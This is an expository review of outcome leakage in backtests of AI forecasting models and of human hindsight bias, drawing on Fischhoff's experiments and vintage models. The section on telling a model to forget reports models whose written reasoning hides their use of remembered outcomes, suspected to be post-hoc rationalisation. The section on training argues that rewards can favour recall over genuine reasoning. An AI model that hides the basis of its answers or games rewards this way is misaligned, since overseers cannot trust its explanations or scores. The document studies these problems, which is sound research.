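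*WorldReasoner* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, drops a question for any model whose training cutoff came after the question opened. Without this filter, models with recent cutoffs look artificially strong. The filter is sound, but the drop in a model's accuracy after its cutoff is a poor measure of leakage, since outdated knowledge may cause some of the drop.

### What a partial memory is worth

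A model doesn't have to remember an outcome clearly to benefit. Zhang and Stadie assume that leakage pulls the forecast part of the way from the honest probability h towards the outcome Y, which is 1 or 0 as in the Brier score. If w is the share of the distance covered, the forecast is

p = (1 − w)h + wY

Subtracting Y from both sides gives p − Y = (1 − w)(h − Y), so the remaining error is 1 − w times the honest one. Squaring it gives (1 − w)²b, where b = (h − Y)² is the honest squared error. The saving is therefore

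b − (1 − w)²b = b·w(2 − w)

Suppose a model would honestly have given 30% to an event that happened, so b is 0.49.

| Share of the outcome absorbed (w) | Forecast | Squared error | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.490 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.240 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.123 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |

A forecast pulled halfway toward the remembered outcome (w = 0.5) gets three quarters of the benefit of full recall, because halving the error cuts the squared error to a quarter. Pairwise accuracy is even more sensitive to memory. The forecast in the example crosses 50% once w exceeds 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, which turns a wrong choice into a right one that earns full credit.

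The saving also depends on b, so leakage matters most where the outcome was a surprise. If the honest forecast was already 90%, b is 0.01, and perfect recall saves only that much. An honest judge in 1990 might have given a sleeping beauty a 5% chance of becoming famous. In that case b would be about 0.90, and a model with half a memory would save 0.68 of it. Leakage can therefore most easily inflate a backtest on the neglected ideas that a trainer most wants a model to recognise, provided that later text covered them well enough for the model to absorb.

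To test the formula, Zhang and Stadie planted leakage in one of two copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base. They trained each copy on another 95 million tokens (words or pieces of words), including news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. One copy's documents stated the outcomes, while the other's omitted them. The number of documents per question varied at random from 0 to 64. A single document that gave the outcome lowered the squared error by about 0.01, 16 lowered it by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063. Questions with no documents showed no effect. With 64 documents, leakage lowered the error by 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and by 0.128 on the hardest fifth.

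The formula predicted the size of the effect well on most questions but overestimated it on the hardest ones, where the model absorbed less of the outcome. It also leaves out misleading leakage, such as the later success of multi-task networks in the 2017 example. The formula is best read as an approximate upper limit for surprising outcomes. The experiment covers only one base model.

### Using a known cutoff or a clean control

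Measuring leakage requires information from outside the backtest, such as the model's training cutoff. The model's ability to forecast without remembering outcomes should change gradually as questions get later, but its memory of outcomes should stop at the cutoff. If the average error jumps at the cutoff, the size of the jump measures the leakage just before it. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

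The method assumes that nothing else about the questions changes abruptly at the cutoff, and that the tester knows when the cutoff was. Paleka and colleagues warn that developers publish cutoffs to tell users when answers may become unreliable, not to guarantee that the training data contains no later text. A model's knowledge can extend a few months past the stated date. The release date is a strict limit on what a model can know if its weights stay fixed afterward, but it may fall long after most of the training text ends, so using it as the cutoff would blur the jump.

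In the planted-leakage experiment, error jumped at the artificial cutoff by 0.052 in the copy that had seen outcomes and by 0.012 in the other copy. The method located the leakage correctly but overstated it, since seeing the outcomes had reduced error by an average of only 0.024 per question. Part of the overstatement arose because 83% of the planted documents reported that the event had not happened, so the copy learned to lean towards "no". This did little harm on the questions it had read about but made its later forecasts worse, which widened the jump.

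This method works poorly with citation labels because a paper gathers citations gradually, while a forecasting question usually resolves on a particular day. A model whose training data ends in 2020 has already been trained on data from three of the five years that settle the Transformer question. There would be no sharp jump at the cutoff, so a tester could easily miss the leakage.

Zhang and Stadie's other method compares the model with a control model that cannot have seen the outcomes. Suppose the tested model has an average error of 0.15 on the older questions and 0.20 on the newer ones, while the control goes from 0.18 to 0.21. The control's increase of 0.03 is the effect of recency. The remaining 0.02 of the tested model's increase is leakage, so its corrected error on the older questions is 0.17. The control can be worse overall, because only the changes matter, but its performance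 must change over time as the tested model's would without leakage. A control too weak to use recent knowledge will show little change, and the method will count the stronger model's recency effect as leakage.

When Zhang and Stadie used GPT-3.5-Turbo as the control for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, they measured an apparent leakage of 0.055. When they used GPT-5, which they had selected beforehand for its similar response to timing, they found no significant leakage in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B or four other models. But these tests could have missed leakage below a threshold that ranged from 0.046 to 0.098, depending on the model. GPT-5 was also an imperfect control, though better than GPT-3.5-Turbo, because its performance followed a somewhat different trend from Qwen3.5's.

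The cutoff method gave one positive result on current forecasting models. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5's answers with forecasts that GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.1 had made before the outcomes were known. GPT-5.5's advantage fell by 0.078 (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124) at its December 2025 cutoff, nearly a third of the 0.25 a forecaster gets by always answering 50%. But only 60 of the questions came from before the cutoff. A separate comparison with models from other companies found a smaller drop of 0.034, which could have been chance, and none of the other three models in it showed a significant drop at its own cutoff.

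The evidence is clearer for programming problems, where earlier work had already documented contamination. Relative to control models, GPT-4o's solve rate was about 9 percentage points higher on problems from just before its cutoff than on those from just after. The gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about 9.5 points. Neither model showed a significant jump at the other dates tested. The procedure can therefore detect substantial leakage, so its failure to find any in most forecasting models suggests that the effect there is moderate, but does not show that it is absent.

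### Telling a model to forget

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to use only information from before a certain date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether US growth had exceeded 2.5% in particular quarters. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% for later ones, so the instruction made no visible difference. For quarters after the model's real cutoff in October 2023, its accuracy was 40%.

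In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the same remedy on nine models and 477 forecasting questions. They told the models to answer as of 1 January 2023, then compared their scores on questions from before every model's cutoff with their scores on questions from after all the cutoffs. The instruction closed 48% of the gap overall. It closed 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, probably because elections and wars get far more coverage. If so, the instruction should work least well for famous papers.

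Some of the remaining gap may be due to recency, for the reasons Zhang and Stadie give. Li and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations with questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff and after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a Brier score of 0.136 and GPT-5.1 had 0.204, although the two did about equally well on later questions. This makes it unlikely that the questions were simply easy. But DeepSeek-V3.2's training text also included more legitimate news from the months before the outcomes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of remembering the outcomes.

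Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reveal whether it used knowledge of the outcome. When told to respect the cutoff date, the models in this study didn't mention later events in more than 98% of their written explanations, yet their forecasts still benefited from that knowledge. The three models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length mentioned later events least often but had a larger average gap, 0.086 against 0.064 for the other six. Li and colleagues suspect that such training teaches a model to build an acceptable argument for an answer it already has. The gap may also be larger because stronger models remember more.

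A model might fail to follow the instruction because it gets the order of events wrong. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, had models put events from their training data in chronological order. GPT-4.1 ordered five events correctly in 45% of trials and never ordered twenty correctly. GPT-5 made no mistakes at any list length when set to medium or high reasoning effort. Errors in chronology are therefore a poor explanation for leakage in the newest models.

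Better prompts help somewhat. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, had a model restate its pretended cutoff in a sentence, recall a relevant fact from before that date, and then answer. They tested this on questions whose answers depend on a later event that the question doesn't mention. The two extra steps raised GPT-4o's success rate from 50.5% to 66.4%, while asking it to think step by step lowered the rate to 25.1%, perhaps because longer reasoning led the model to recall later facts. An answer counted as a success if it fitted the earlier date, which a model can manage by role-playing. A probability forecast is a harder test, because a faint memory of the outcome can shift the forecast without appearing in the text.

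### Hiding names and subtracting the memory

A tester can remove the details that trigger a model's memory instead of asking it to ignore what it remembers. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman cite evidence that hiding company names in short news headlines can remove look-ahead bias. Longer texts contain more identifying clues. Lopez-Lira and colleagues replaced the names, numbers, places and dates in transcripts of companies' earnings calls with placeholders, but GPT-4o still identified every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft. It also recognised a call by Ethan Allen, a much less famous furniture company, and named the right quarter.

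Removing names from an abstract often doesn't hide which paper it describes. A tester can delete "Transformer" and the authors' names from the abstract of "Attention Is All You Need", but the description of a translation network that uses only attention still identifies the paper. A vaguer description would be harder to recognise but also harder to judge, because the details that identify a paper are often the idea itself. Even if the model can't name the paper, it has learned which methods and subjects later succeeded.

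Another approach corrects the model's answer as it is being written. Before choosing each word, a language model calculates a score for every possible next word. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, run the model twice for each stock-trading decision, once with the full financial data and once with a prompt designed to bring out its memory of that company and date. They then combine the two sets of scores:

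adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with the data − α × score from memory

Suppose "buy" leads "sell" by 2 points with the data and by 3 points from memory alone. With α = 1, the adjusted lead is 2 × 2 − 3 = 1, so "buy" still leads, but by less. The method, called FinCAD, raises α on dates where the model's predictions from memory are unusually confident.

On five well-known stocks, FinCAD cut the trading returns of one model, Qwen2.5-14B, by an average of 45.4% for 2010 to 2020, years covered by the model's training text. It hardly changed returns for 2025, after the model's cutoff. This difference would be expected if FinCAD removed the model's memory of past outcomes, but it is partly a result of the method's design, because FinCAD is meant to switch off when the model shows no special confidence about a date.

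A more informative test compared eleven models' ranking on the old data with their ranking in 2025. Before the correction, the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.779. FinCAD raised it to 0.846, whereas hiding names lowered it to 0.547 and a stronger instruction to ignore the future lowered it to 0.482. The evidence is limited because it covers only eleven models, none with more than 14 billion weights, and one later year. FinCAD's developers say that it removes leakage only partially.

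Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, adjust a large model's output using two small helper models, one trained on text to be forgotten and one on text to be kept. When the first helper gives a word a much higher probability than the second does, the method lowers that word's score in the large model. This greatly reduced a 27-billion-parameter model's recall of company mergers, with almost no loss on a general knowledge test. The correction can go wrong if the helpers' predictions fit a different answer format from the large model's. Merchant and Levy didn't check whether the corrected model forecasts like one whose training stopped earlier, which a backtest requires.

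Further training to make a model forget has the same weakness. Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that the model's answers can't show whether the training removed the information or only suppressed it. For research, the training would have to remove nearly everything written about a field since the as-of date. Doing that without damaging the model's knowledge of earlier science would be much harder than removing a list of mergers.

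### When training rewards recall

Leakage in training can change how a model answers, while leakage in a test only makes the score misleading. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, argue that a model doesn't need to search for evidence or reason about an outcome it has already learned, so training on that outcome improves neither skill.

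This could happen under GRPO. Suppose the model answers the Transformer question eight times. In four answers it recalls that the paper became famous, and all four are right. In the other four it compares the ideas, and two are right. As in the earlier example with six right answers out of eight, each right answer has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one has −1.73. The average advantage is 0.58 for the answers that used recall and (2 × 0.58 − 2 × 1.73)/4, or −0.58, for those that compared the ideas. Training therefore makes recall more likely and comparison less likely, even though the trainer wants the model to learn comparison.

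Outcomes that the model remembers perfectly do less harm, because the model learns nothing from a question when all eight of its answers are right. The main risk comes from outcomes it only partly remembers, which it recalls in some attempts but not in others.

A Brier reward doesn't solve the problem. The proof that it encourages honest probabilities defines the true chance of an event as its chance given what the model knows, so if the model knows that the event happened, the honest probability is 100%. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains forecasting agents by reinforcement learning, therefore states no-leakage conditions for its version of the proof. A model trained on outcomes it remembers gets the highest reward by giving extreme probabilities, and it may keep giving them for new papers, whose outcomes it can't remember. Lee and colleagues warn that probabilities close to 0% or 100% in training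 are a sign that the model isn't searching or reasoning properly.

No published study seems to have tested this directly. The experiment would need two copies of a model, only one of which had been trained on documents containing the outcomes. Researchers would give both the same training on the same past questions, then compare their forecasts of events not covered in either copy's training data. Zhang and Stadie built a suitable pair of models but didn't train them to forecast. The copy trained on the outcomes made worse forecasts of events after the cutoff because it leaned towards "no". This is a small example of a tendency that helps on old questions but not on new ones, though it came from training on documents rather than from a reward.

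The closest evidence on rewards comes from mathematics. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined why Qwen2.5 models improved on MATH-500, a standard problem set, even when the rewards were random. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's rate was zero on problems published after its release. The model had evidently seen MATH-500 in pretraining.

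Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved the Qwen model's answers, while random rewards brought no reliable gain. The researchers attribute the difference to the limit that GRPO places on each update. If a memorised word already has a probability of 85%, a 20% cap on increases never applies, because a 20% increase would take the probability past 100%. The limit on decreases still applies, so random rewards tend to make such words more likely, which brings out the memorised answer.

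This shows that reinforcement learning can bring out memories while appearing to teach a skill. It doesn't show that training on memorised problems makes a model worse at new ones. The model's solutions to MATH-500 changed somewhat more with correct rewards than with random ones, which suggests that some real learning can happen on contaminated material. Forecasting may be more vulnerable, because a mathematics problem contains everything needed to solve it, whereas picking the winner of a pair from the evidence available in 2017 may have been little better than guessing. Recall has a much larger advantage when reasoning from the evidence is right only slightly more than half the time.

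### Keeping remembered outcomes out of training

Studies of research judgment only partly guard against models already knowing the outcome. Mule and colleagues argue that their model is unlikely to have memorised the answers, because each answer compares two methods on one of 1,918 leaderboards and is seldom stated in any text. This argument is reasonable for answer leakage, but a model trained on text showing that one method became standard while another disappeared can often pick the winner without having seen the leaderboard. They also trained Llama 3.1, whose cutoff is December 2023, and tested it on results from 2024 onwards. That keeps the test set clean but doesn't establish what the model learned from training examples that predate its cutoff.

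Filtering the articles a model is given by date is not enough either. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on about 50,000 forecasting questions and gave it only articles published at least a month before each outcome. The training set also included 2,000 questions from 2024. Alibaba has not documented when Qwen3's training text ends, so the model may have seen some of those outcomes in pretraining.

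Lee and colleagues suggest training on past events that models remember poorly, or on invented events whose outcomes differ from history. The first kind includes comparisons between two items whose individual facts are well known, and pairs of obscure papers would also fit. It is unclear whether practice on such cases improves forecasts in general. If cases were chosen because a model gets them wrong, the training set would also be full of surprising outcomes, and a model could learn from it that the less promising paper usually does better.

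The cleanest design uses only outcomes from after the model's release. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) did this with 2,113 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Every question's as-of date and outcome came after the release of the base model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The reward was based on the Brier score. Training reduced the average gap between the model's stated confidence and the actual frequency of events from 0.185 to 0.128, and searches per question from 3.8 to 2.25.

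The trained model's Brier score was 0.254, slightly better than the 0.256 of Claude Opus 4.5, a much larger model. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, slightly better than both. The questions were hard because Afifi and colleagues kept only those on which the market was still undecided. Still, the training mostly made the model less overconfident, and there is little sign that it learned to tell which events would happen.

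Those questions resolved within 7 to 90 days. Research labels take years, and a model's training data can show which papers are ahead long before the final count. A strictly clean example therefore needs a model released before the papers appeared. For five-year citation labels complete by December 2026, that means a model from 2021 or earlier, roughly GPT-3's generation.

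## Hindsight bias in people

People also find it hard to judge the 2017 papers as if they didn't know about the Transformer's success. Psychologists call this hindsight bias and have studied it for half a century. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) describes it as the tendency to think, after an event, that it was easier to predict than it had seemed beforehand. In the paper's example, a voter in August 2008 gives Barack Obama a 60% chance of becoming president. After Obama wins, the same voter decides that the chance in August was at least 80%.

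Changing one's mind after learning an outcome is often reasonable. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, give the example of drawing balls from an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue, putting each ball back before the next draw. The first four draws produce two of each colour, so the chance of blue on the fifth is 50%. The fifth ball is blue. If every mix was equally likely at the start, the chance of blue on the next draw is now 4/7, or 57%, and it is sensible to conclude that the urn probably held more blue balls than red all along. But the right forecast for the fifth draw, given only the first four, was still 50%, and hindsight bias is the mistake of thinking it should have been higher.

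Similarly, a researcher in 2026 should think more highly of attention than researchers did in 2017. But it would be a mistake to conclude that anyone reading the two abstracts in June 2017 should have been 90% sure.

Roese and Vohs distinguish three forms of the bias. People misremember what they predicted, believe that the outcome had to happen, or believe that they could have foreseen it. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff used the term "creeping determinism" for the tendency to see a known outcome as having been relatively inevitable. Unlike philosophical determinism, this tendency does not require a conscious belief that whatever happens has to happen.

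### The Gurkha experiments

Fischhoff published the classic experiments in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003). Students read a passage of about 150 words on the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and knew the mountains, whereas the older British commanders were used to fighting on plains. One group read only the passage. Each of four other groups also read a sentence that presented a different one of four possible outcomes as the real one, so three of these groups received false information. Everyone then estimated the probability of each outcome based on the passage.

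| Outcome | Average estimate without an outcome | Average estimate after reading that this outcome occurred |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (what really happened) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

These figures come from groups of 20 English-speaking students. Fischhoff repeated the experiment with Hebrew speakers and with three other cases, a near-riot in Atlanta and two patients in psychotherapy. In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they had read that it occurred. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points. The increase relative to the initial odds was largest for outcomes that students had thought unlikely. Only 2.1% of the students who read an outcome gave it a probability of 100%.

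The outcome also changed which parts of the passage the students thought were important. One sentence reported that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Hebrew-speaking students who read no outcome rated its relevance at 4.28 on a seven-point scale. Those who read that the British had won gave it 5.78, and those who read that the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.11.

This experiment alone doesn't prove that the students made a mistake, because a reader might learn something about colonial wars from a report of a British victory, and nobody can calculate the correct probability of a unique event. Fischhoff therefore asked another 80 students to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. If they could do this, their estimates should have matched those of students who had read no outcome. They instead rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher, which was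 not significantly different from the original 10.8-point gap. The comparison is imperfect because Fischhoff reused the uninformed groups from the first experiment instead of randomly assigning students to both conditions.

A third experiment, with 94 students, had its own comparison group. The students had to guess how other students, who did not know the outcome, had answered. Those who had read an outcome estimated the others' probability for it at 8.7 points higher than the comparison group did. Someone assessing a funding panel's decisions from 2017 faces much the same task and is likely to overestimate how much the panel could have foreseen.

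### Remembered predictions

Fischhoff and Beyth tested whether people make the same mistake about their own forecasts. In 1972 they asked Israeli students to estimate the probabilities of 15 possible results of President Nixon's visit to China or to the Soviet Union. One was that Nixon would meet Mao Zedong at least once. Between two weeks and several months after the visit, they asked the students to recall their original probabilities, or to reconstruct any they had forgotten.

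For events they believed had happened, about three quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. The effect was weaker for events they believed had not happened, where 57% mostly remembered giving lower probabilities than they had. In lines fitted to the typical answers, a forecast of 20% was remembered as about 61% if the student thought the event had happened, and as about 20% if not. These figures are rough because some points on the lines rest on five or fewer answers.

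The revised memories removed most of the surprises. The students believed that 10% of the events they had originally given a 0% chance had happened, but that hardly any of the events they remembered rating below 30% had. A forecaster who misremembers predictions this way has little reason to improve. Roese and Vohs cite a study in which investment bankers with more hindsight bias earned less, although that correlation doesn't show that the bias lowered their earnings.

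*The Perceived Informativeness of Factual Information* (Fischhoff, 1976) separated hindsight bias from ordinary forgetting, which would produce errors in both directions. Two groups of 40 people answered general knowledge questions, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and then tried to remember their answers to 25 of them. The group that did not see the correct answers made 86 memory errors. In 40 of these, people remembered a wrong answer as right, and in 46 they remembered a right answer as wrong. The other group saw the correct answers before trying to remember, and 52 of its 79 errors were wrong answers remembered as right. Both groups remembered over 90% of their choices correctly, so the bias affected only a small share of the answers, mostly ones people had been unsure of.

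### Research results that seem obvious

In *On the Psychology of Experimental Surprises*, Paul Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) found the same tendency in judgments of scientific results. Participants read about experiments, such as one in which researchers treated a hurricane with a chemical to see whether it would strengthen or weaken. People who learned the first result were more confident that repeat trials would produce it again than people who only imagined it. Both groups were reasoning from the same first result, so learning from that result can't easily explain the difference. A reviewer who thinks a finding was obvious may be making this mistake.

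Recent attempts to repeat the classic studies have had mixed results. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the Gurkha experiment in which participants had to ignore the outcome. With 890 participants, they found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations, according to FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. They also repeated the study of scientific results with 608 participants and found an average effect of 0.40, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*.

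But *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), a preregistered replication with 431 people in Brazil, found no significant difference between judgments made with and without the outcome. The pooled effect across all comparisons was only 0.12. FORRT also lists a failed replication from 2024, but its description closely resembles the Brazilian study's, so the two may share a sample. The size of the effect in this particular experiment is therefore uncertain. The wider evidence doesn't depend on it, since Roese and Vohs count more than 800 papers on the bias, in fields including medicine, law, business and sport.

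Expertise doesn't reliably protect people from hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs report that a 1991 meta-analysis linked expertise to less hindsight bias, but that a 2004 meta-analysis, with more studies and a stricter definition of expertise, found no link. A tester therefore can't assume that a distinguished researcher will reconstruct the uncertainty of 2017 better than a student.

### What reduces the bias

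Warning people about hindsight bias does very little to reduce it. In the general knowledge experiments, Fischhoff urged some participants to consider their judgments more carefully and told others about the bias and how they might avoid it, but neither approach had an appreciable effect. Imagining someone who doesn't know the answer may even make the bias worse. Barnard College describes a study by the psychologist Lisa Son in which participants who tried this recognised hindsight bias in other people but could not recall their own earlier ignorance.

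The most consistently successful way to reduce hindsight bias is to explain how things could have turned out differently. Slovic and Fischhoff reduced the bias by having people consider how an experiment might have produced another result. Roese and Vohs describe a similar study in which physicians read a patient's symptoms, several possible diagnoses and the correct one. Those who had to give a reason why each diagnosis might have been true showed less hindsight bias than the others, but still showed some.

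For the two 2017 papers, a judge might write that a single network for many tasks promised wider use, and that the Transformer's gains came on one heavily studied task. Two or three such reasons are enough. People who have to think of ten find it hard and take the difficulty as a sign that the alternative was implausible, which can strengthen the bias.

A written forecast helps only if someone keeps it and looks at it again. Fischhoff and Beyth also tested students who had made no prediction before Nixon's visits and only later estimated what they would have said. These students showed about as much bias as those who had made predictions, so stating a probability seems to give little protection. Fischhoff and Beyth could measure the error because they had kept the first questionnaires. Sealing a prediction also preserves the original, and it stops the forecaster from changing it.

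When nobody made a forecast, other documents from the time can help. Fischhoff's later essay *For Those Condemned to Study the Past* recommends looking for records such as transcripts of the information that reached the American command at Pearl Harbor before the attack. It also mentions that Douglas Freeman tried to learn nothing about later events while writing about each period of Robert E. Lee's life, but notes that he could hardly have avoided knowing that Lee surrendered at Appomattox.

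### Comparing people with models

The comparison works well for the basic effect. The previous section described how far a forecast is pulled from its honest value towards the outcome, and the same measure can be applied to the Gurkha table. Reading of a British victory raised the probability students gave it from 33.8% to 57.2%, which is 35% of the distance to certainty. For the other three outcomes, the shift was between 17% and 23% of the distance. A forecaster who moved 35% of the way towards the true outcome would get 58% of the reduction in squared error that perfect recall would bring. Hindsight can therefore greatly improve a person's backtest score even if they still feel unsure.

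Instructions to ignore the outcome have had limited success with both people and language models. They removed about 15% of the effect in Fischhoff's second experiment, which tested people, and closed about half of the gap in Li, Wang and colleagues' study of nine language models. These percentages can't be compared directly, because legitimate recent knowledge probably also contributed to the models' gap.

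People can also absorb an outcome indirectly. *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating* (Kreis, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which participants estimated a value for each of several objects and then learned the true values of other objects of the same kind. Their memories of their first estimates still moved towards the true values, and they also became better at estimating new objects. A language model trained on ten years of papers on attention is in a similar position, even if its training data never included the citation count of the paper it is judging.

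Knowledge of an outcome is harder to remove from people than from models. A developer can train another model on text that ends earlier, or train two copies that differ only in whether they saw the outcome, but nobody can restore an AI researcher's 2016 state of mind. Psychologists therefore compare different people, some of whom never learn the outcome. Finding such people is easy for an obscure war of 1814, but almost impossible for the Transformer if the participants have to be AI researchers.

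A model may also recall an outcome without reinterpreting any evidence. For example, Llama-3.3-70B recalled the jump in Kodak's share price without seeing any news about the company. In Fischhoff's experiments, by contrast, the outcome changed how students read the passage. Fischhoff's preferred explanation is that people immediately merge an outcome with everything else they know about an event.

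Hiding a paper's title can prevent simple recall but not reinterpretation, so the remedy depends on which is occurring. Fischhoff's relevance ratings suggest a way to tell them apart. A tester could have a model rate how much each sentence in an abstract affects the paper's prospects, then compare its ratings with those of a similar model trained only on earlier text. If the two models give similar ratings but different predictions, recall is the more likely explanation.

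People also have motives for hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs explain that people like to see the world as orderly and to think well of their own judgment. Spectators of an election tend to claim they knew the result all along, while people who feel responsible for a failure may insist nobody could have seen it coming. We need not assume a language model has such motives, but it learns from text by people who do, including many accounts that make the Transformer's success look inevitable.

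### Hindsight among the people who build the test

Human hindsight can affect a backtest even if the model being tested has none. The people who write the questions usually know the answers, so they are poor judges of how difficult the questions are. In the 1976 experiments, a third group of 40 people saw the general knowledge questions with the correct answers marked, and estimated how they would have answered without help. On 19 of the 25 questions, they overestimated how well they would have done. A tester who looks through pairs of old papers may decide that 70% is a disappointing score, even if researchers at the time would have done no better. The only way to find out how difficult the questions are is to give them to people who don't know the outcomes, which in practice means using obscure papers.

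Knowledge of the outcome can also affect the descriptions that a judge reads. Some of the studies above used short summaries instead of full abstracts. Someone shortening the Gurkha passage would probably keep the sentence about officers learning caution if they knew that the British had won, but might cut it if they thought the Gurkhas had. Someone summarising the Transformer paper today might stress how easily the network can be trained on many processors at once, because that later made much larger models possible. Even if every word of the summary came from the 2017 abstract, the selection would still favour details that later proved important. Language models that write the summaries may select details in the same way.

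Experts who rate old papers need to know whether they are judging a paper's eventual importance or whether the project was a good bet at the time. They should use everything they have learned since to judge importance, but ignore later results when judging the bet. An expert who knows that a project failed will tend to find warning signs that nobody noticed at the time. A model trained on such ratings would learn that failed projects were bad choices, even though a sensible researcher has to start some projects that will probably fail.

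Historians recognised the same problem in their own work long before psychologists measured it. In *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931), Herbert Butterfield criticised writers who told English history as a steady advance towards the liberties of their own day, helped by heroes and resisted by villains. "Whig history" now means any account that treats the past as progress towards the present. Fischhoff's essay quotes R. H. Tawney's similar complaint that historians make the existing order look inevitable by pushing the forces that lost into the background. It also repeats David Hackett Fischer's joke about a diary entry that reads "The Hundred Years' War started today".

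Scientists write this kind of history too, particularly in textbooks and review articles. A typical account of machine translation goes from recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, to recurrent networks with attention, and then to the Transformer, which kept only the attention. This account leaves out a translation system that researchers at Facebook posted in May 2017, a month before the Transformer paper. That system used convolutions, a technique best known from image recognition, and it also beat earlier systems on standard tests, so a reader in June 2017 had good reason to take both approaches seriously.

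Roese and Vohs note that the better the story, the stronger the hindsight bias. Fischhoff's essay cites the philosopher Imre Lakatos's observation that scientists recognise an experiment as crucial only decades later, because a research programme with talented supporters can survive a few contrary results. A tester who uses a modern history to decide which questions mattered in 1950 will therefore tend to ask about the experiments that later seemed decisive. Proceedings, grant applications and letters from the time better show what researchers were arguing about, including the approaches they later dropped.

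## Models whose knowledge stops at a past date

A tester can use a model whose training text ended before the papers in question appeared, which avoids the hindsight that AI researchers have today. It is hard to find a model that has an early enough cutoff and is also good enough to judge research.

### The longest horizon a model allows

In a clean test, the as-of date falls on or after the model's training cutoff, and the label is complete by today. If c is the cutoff, t is today and h is the label horizon, then

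h ≤ t − c

The stretch from c to t is the model's clean window. If a model's training text ended in December 2025, a year ago, its longest possible horizon is one year, and only papers published right at the cutoff can be judged over it. With a six-month horizon the tester can use papers from the first six months of the window, and with a three-month horizon, papers from the first nine. Labels based on such short horizons would rank paper A in the earlier example above paper B, which overtook it in the fifth year.

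A ten-year horizon requires a cutoff no later than December 2016, six months before the Transformer paper. No language model of that time could sensibly compare two abstracts. Waiting doesn't solve the problem, because today's models will be ten years out of date by the time they have a ten-year window, and the newer, more capable models will still have shorter windows.

Training on past outcomes cuts the horizon in half. Training labels that run past the test's as-of date reveal later trends, as probably happened with Scientific Judge. They have to be complete before that date, so two horizons must fit into the window one after the other:

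2h ≤ t − c

A December 2016 cutoff therefore allows five-year labels for both training and testing. Ten-year labels for both would require a cutoff in 2006.

### When a model's knowledge really ends

These sums are valid only if the tester knows the cutoff. OpenAI gives October 2023 as the cutoff for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the model normally answers that it has no knowledge of anything later. Paleka and colleagues changed its system prompt, the standing instructions supplied before each conversation, to say that its cutoff was November 2023. The model then answered that Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping on 15 November, a date that became public only on 8 November. They can't rule out a lucky guess, since newspapers in October had discussed a possible visit.

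A stated cutoff may cover only pretraining, while the developer keeps collecting human ratings of answers for later training. Some developers, such as Mistral, state no cutoff. The system prompt can also contain news from after the cutoff. The one for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's stated cutoff was November 2024.

Starting the clean window at the release date avoids these problems, as long as the tester also controls the system prompt. For this version of GPT-4o, that moves the start from October 2023 to August 2024. Losing ten months hardly matters for a ten-year horizon, but it removes most of a one-year window. Paleka and colleagues think a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff might be enough in practice. But developers now release models sooner after their cutoffs, so the buffer may end at about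 the release date.

### Models built from old text

The alternative is to train a new model on old text. A series of these vintage models can have a cutoff for every year, whereas an ordinary model has only one.

Finance researchers built the first yearly series to backtest trading rules without hindsight. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, each in 26 versions whose training text ends in successive years from 1999 to 2024. ChronoBERT has 149 million weights and fills in missing words instead of writing text. Its 1999 version scored 84.7 on GLUE, a set of tests such as deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. BERT, a widely used Google model from 2018, scored 84.5, and Llama 3.1, with more than fifty times as many weights as ChronoBERT, scored 86.3. These tests require little knowledge of the world,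 so the result shows that old text is enough to learn English but doesn't measure the ability to judge research.

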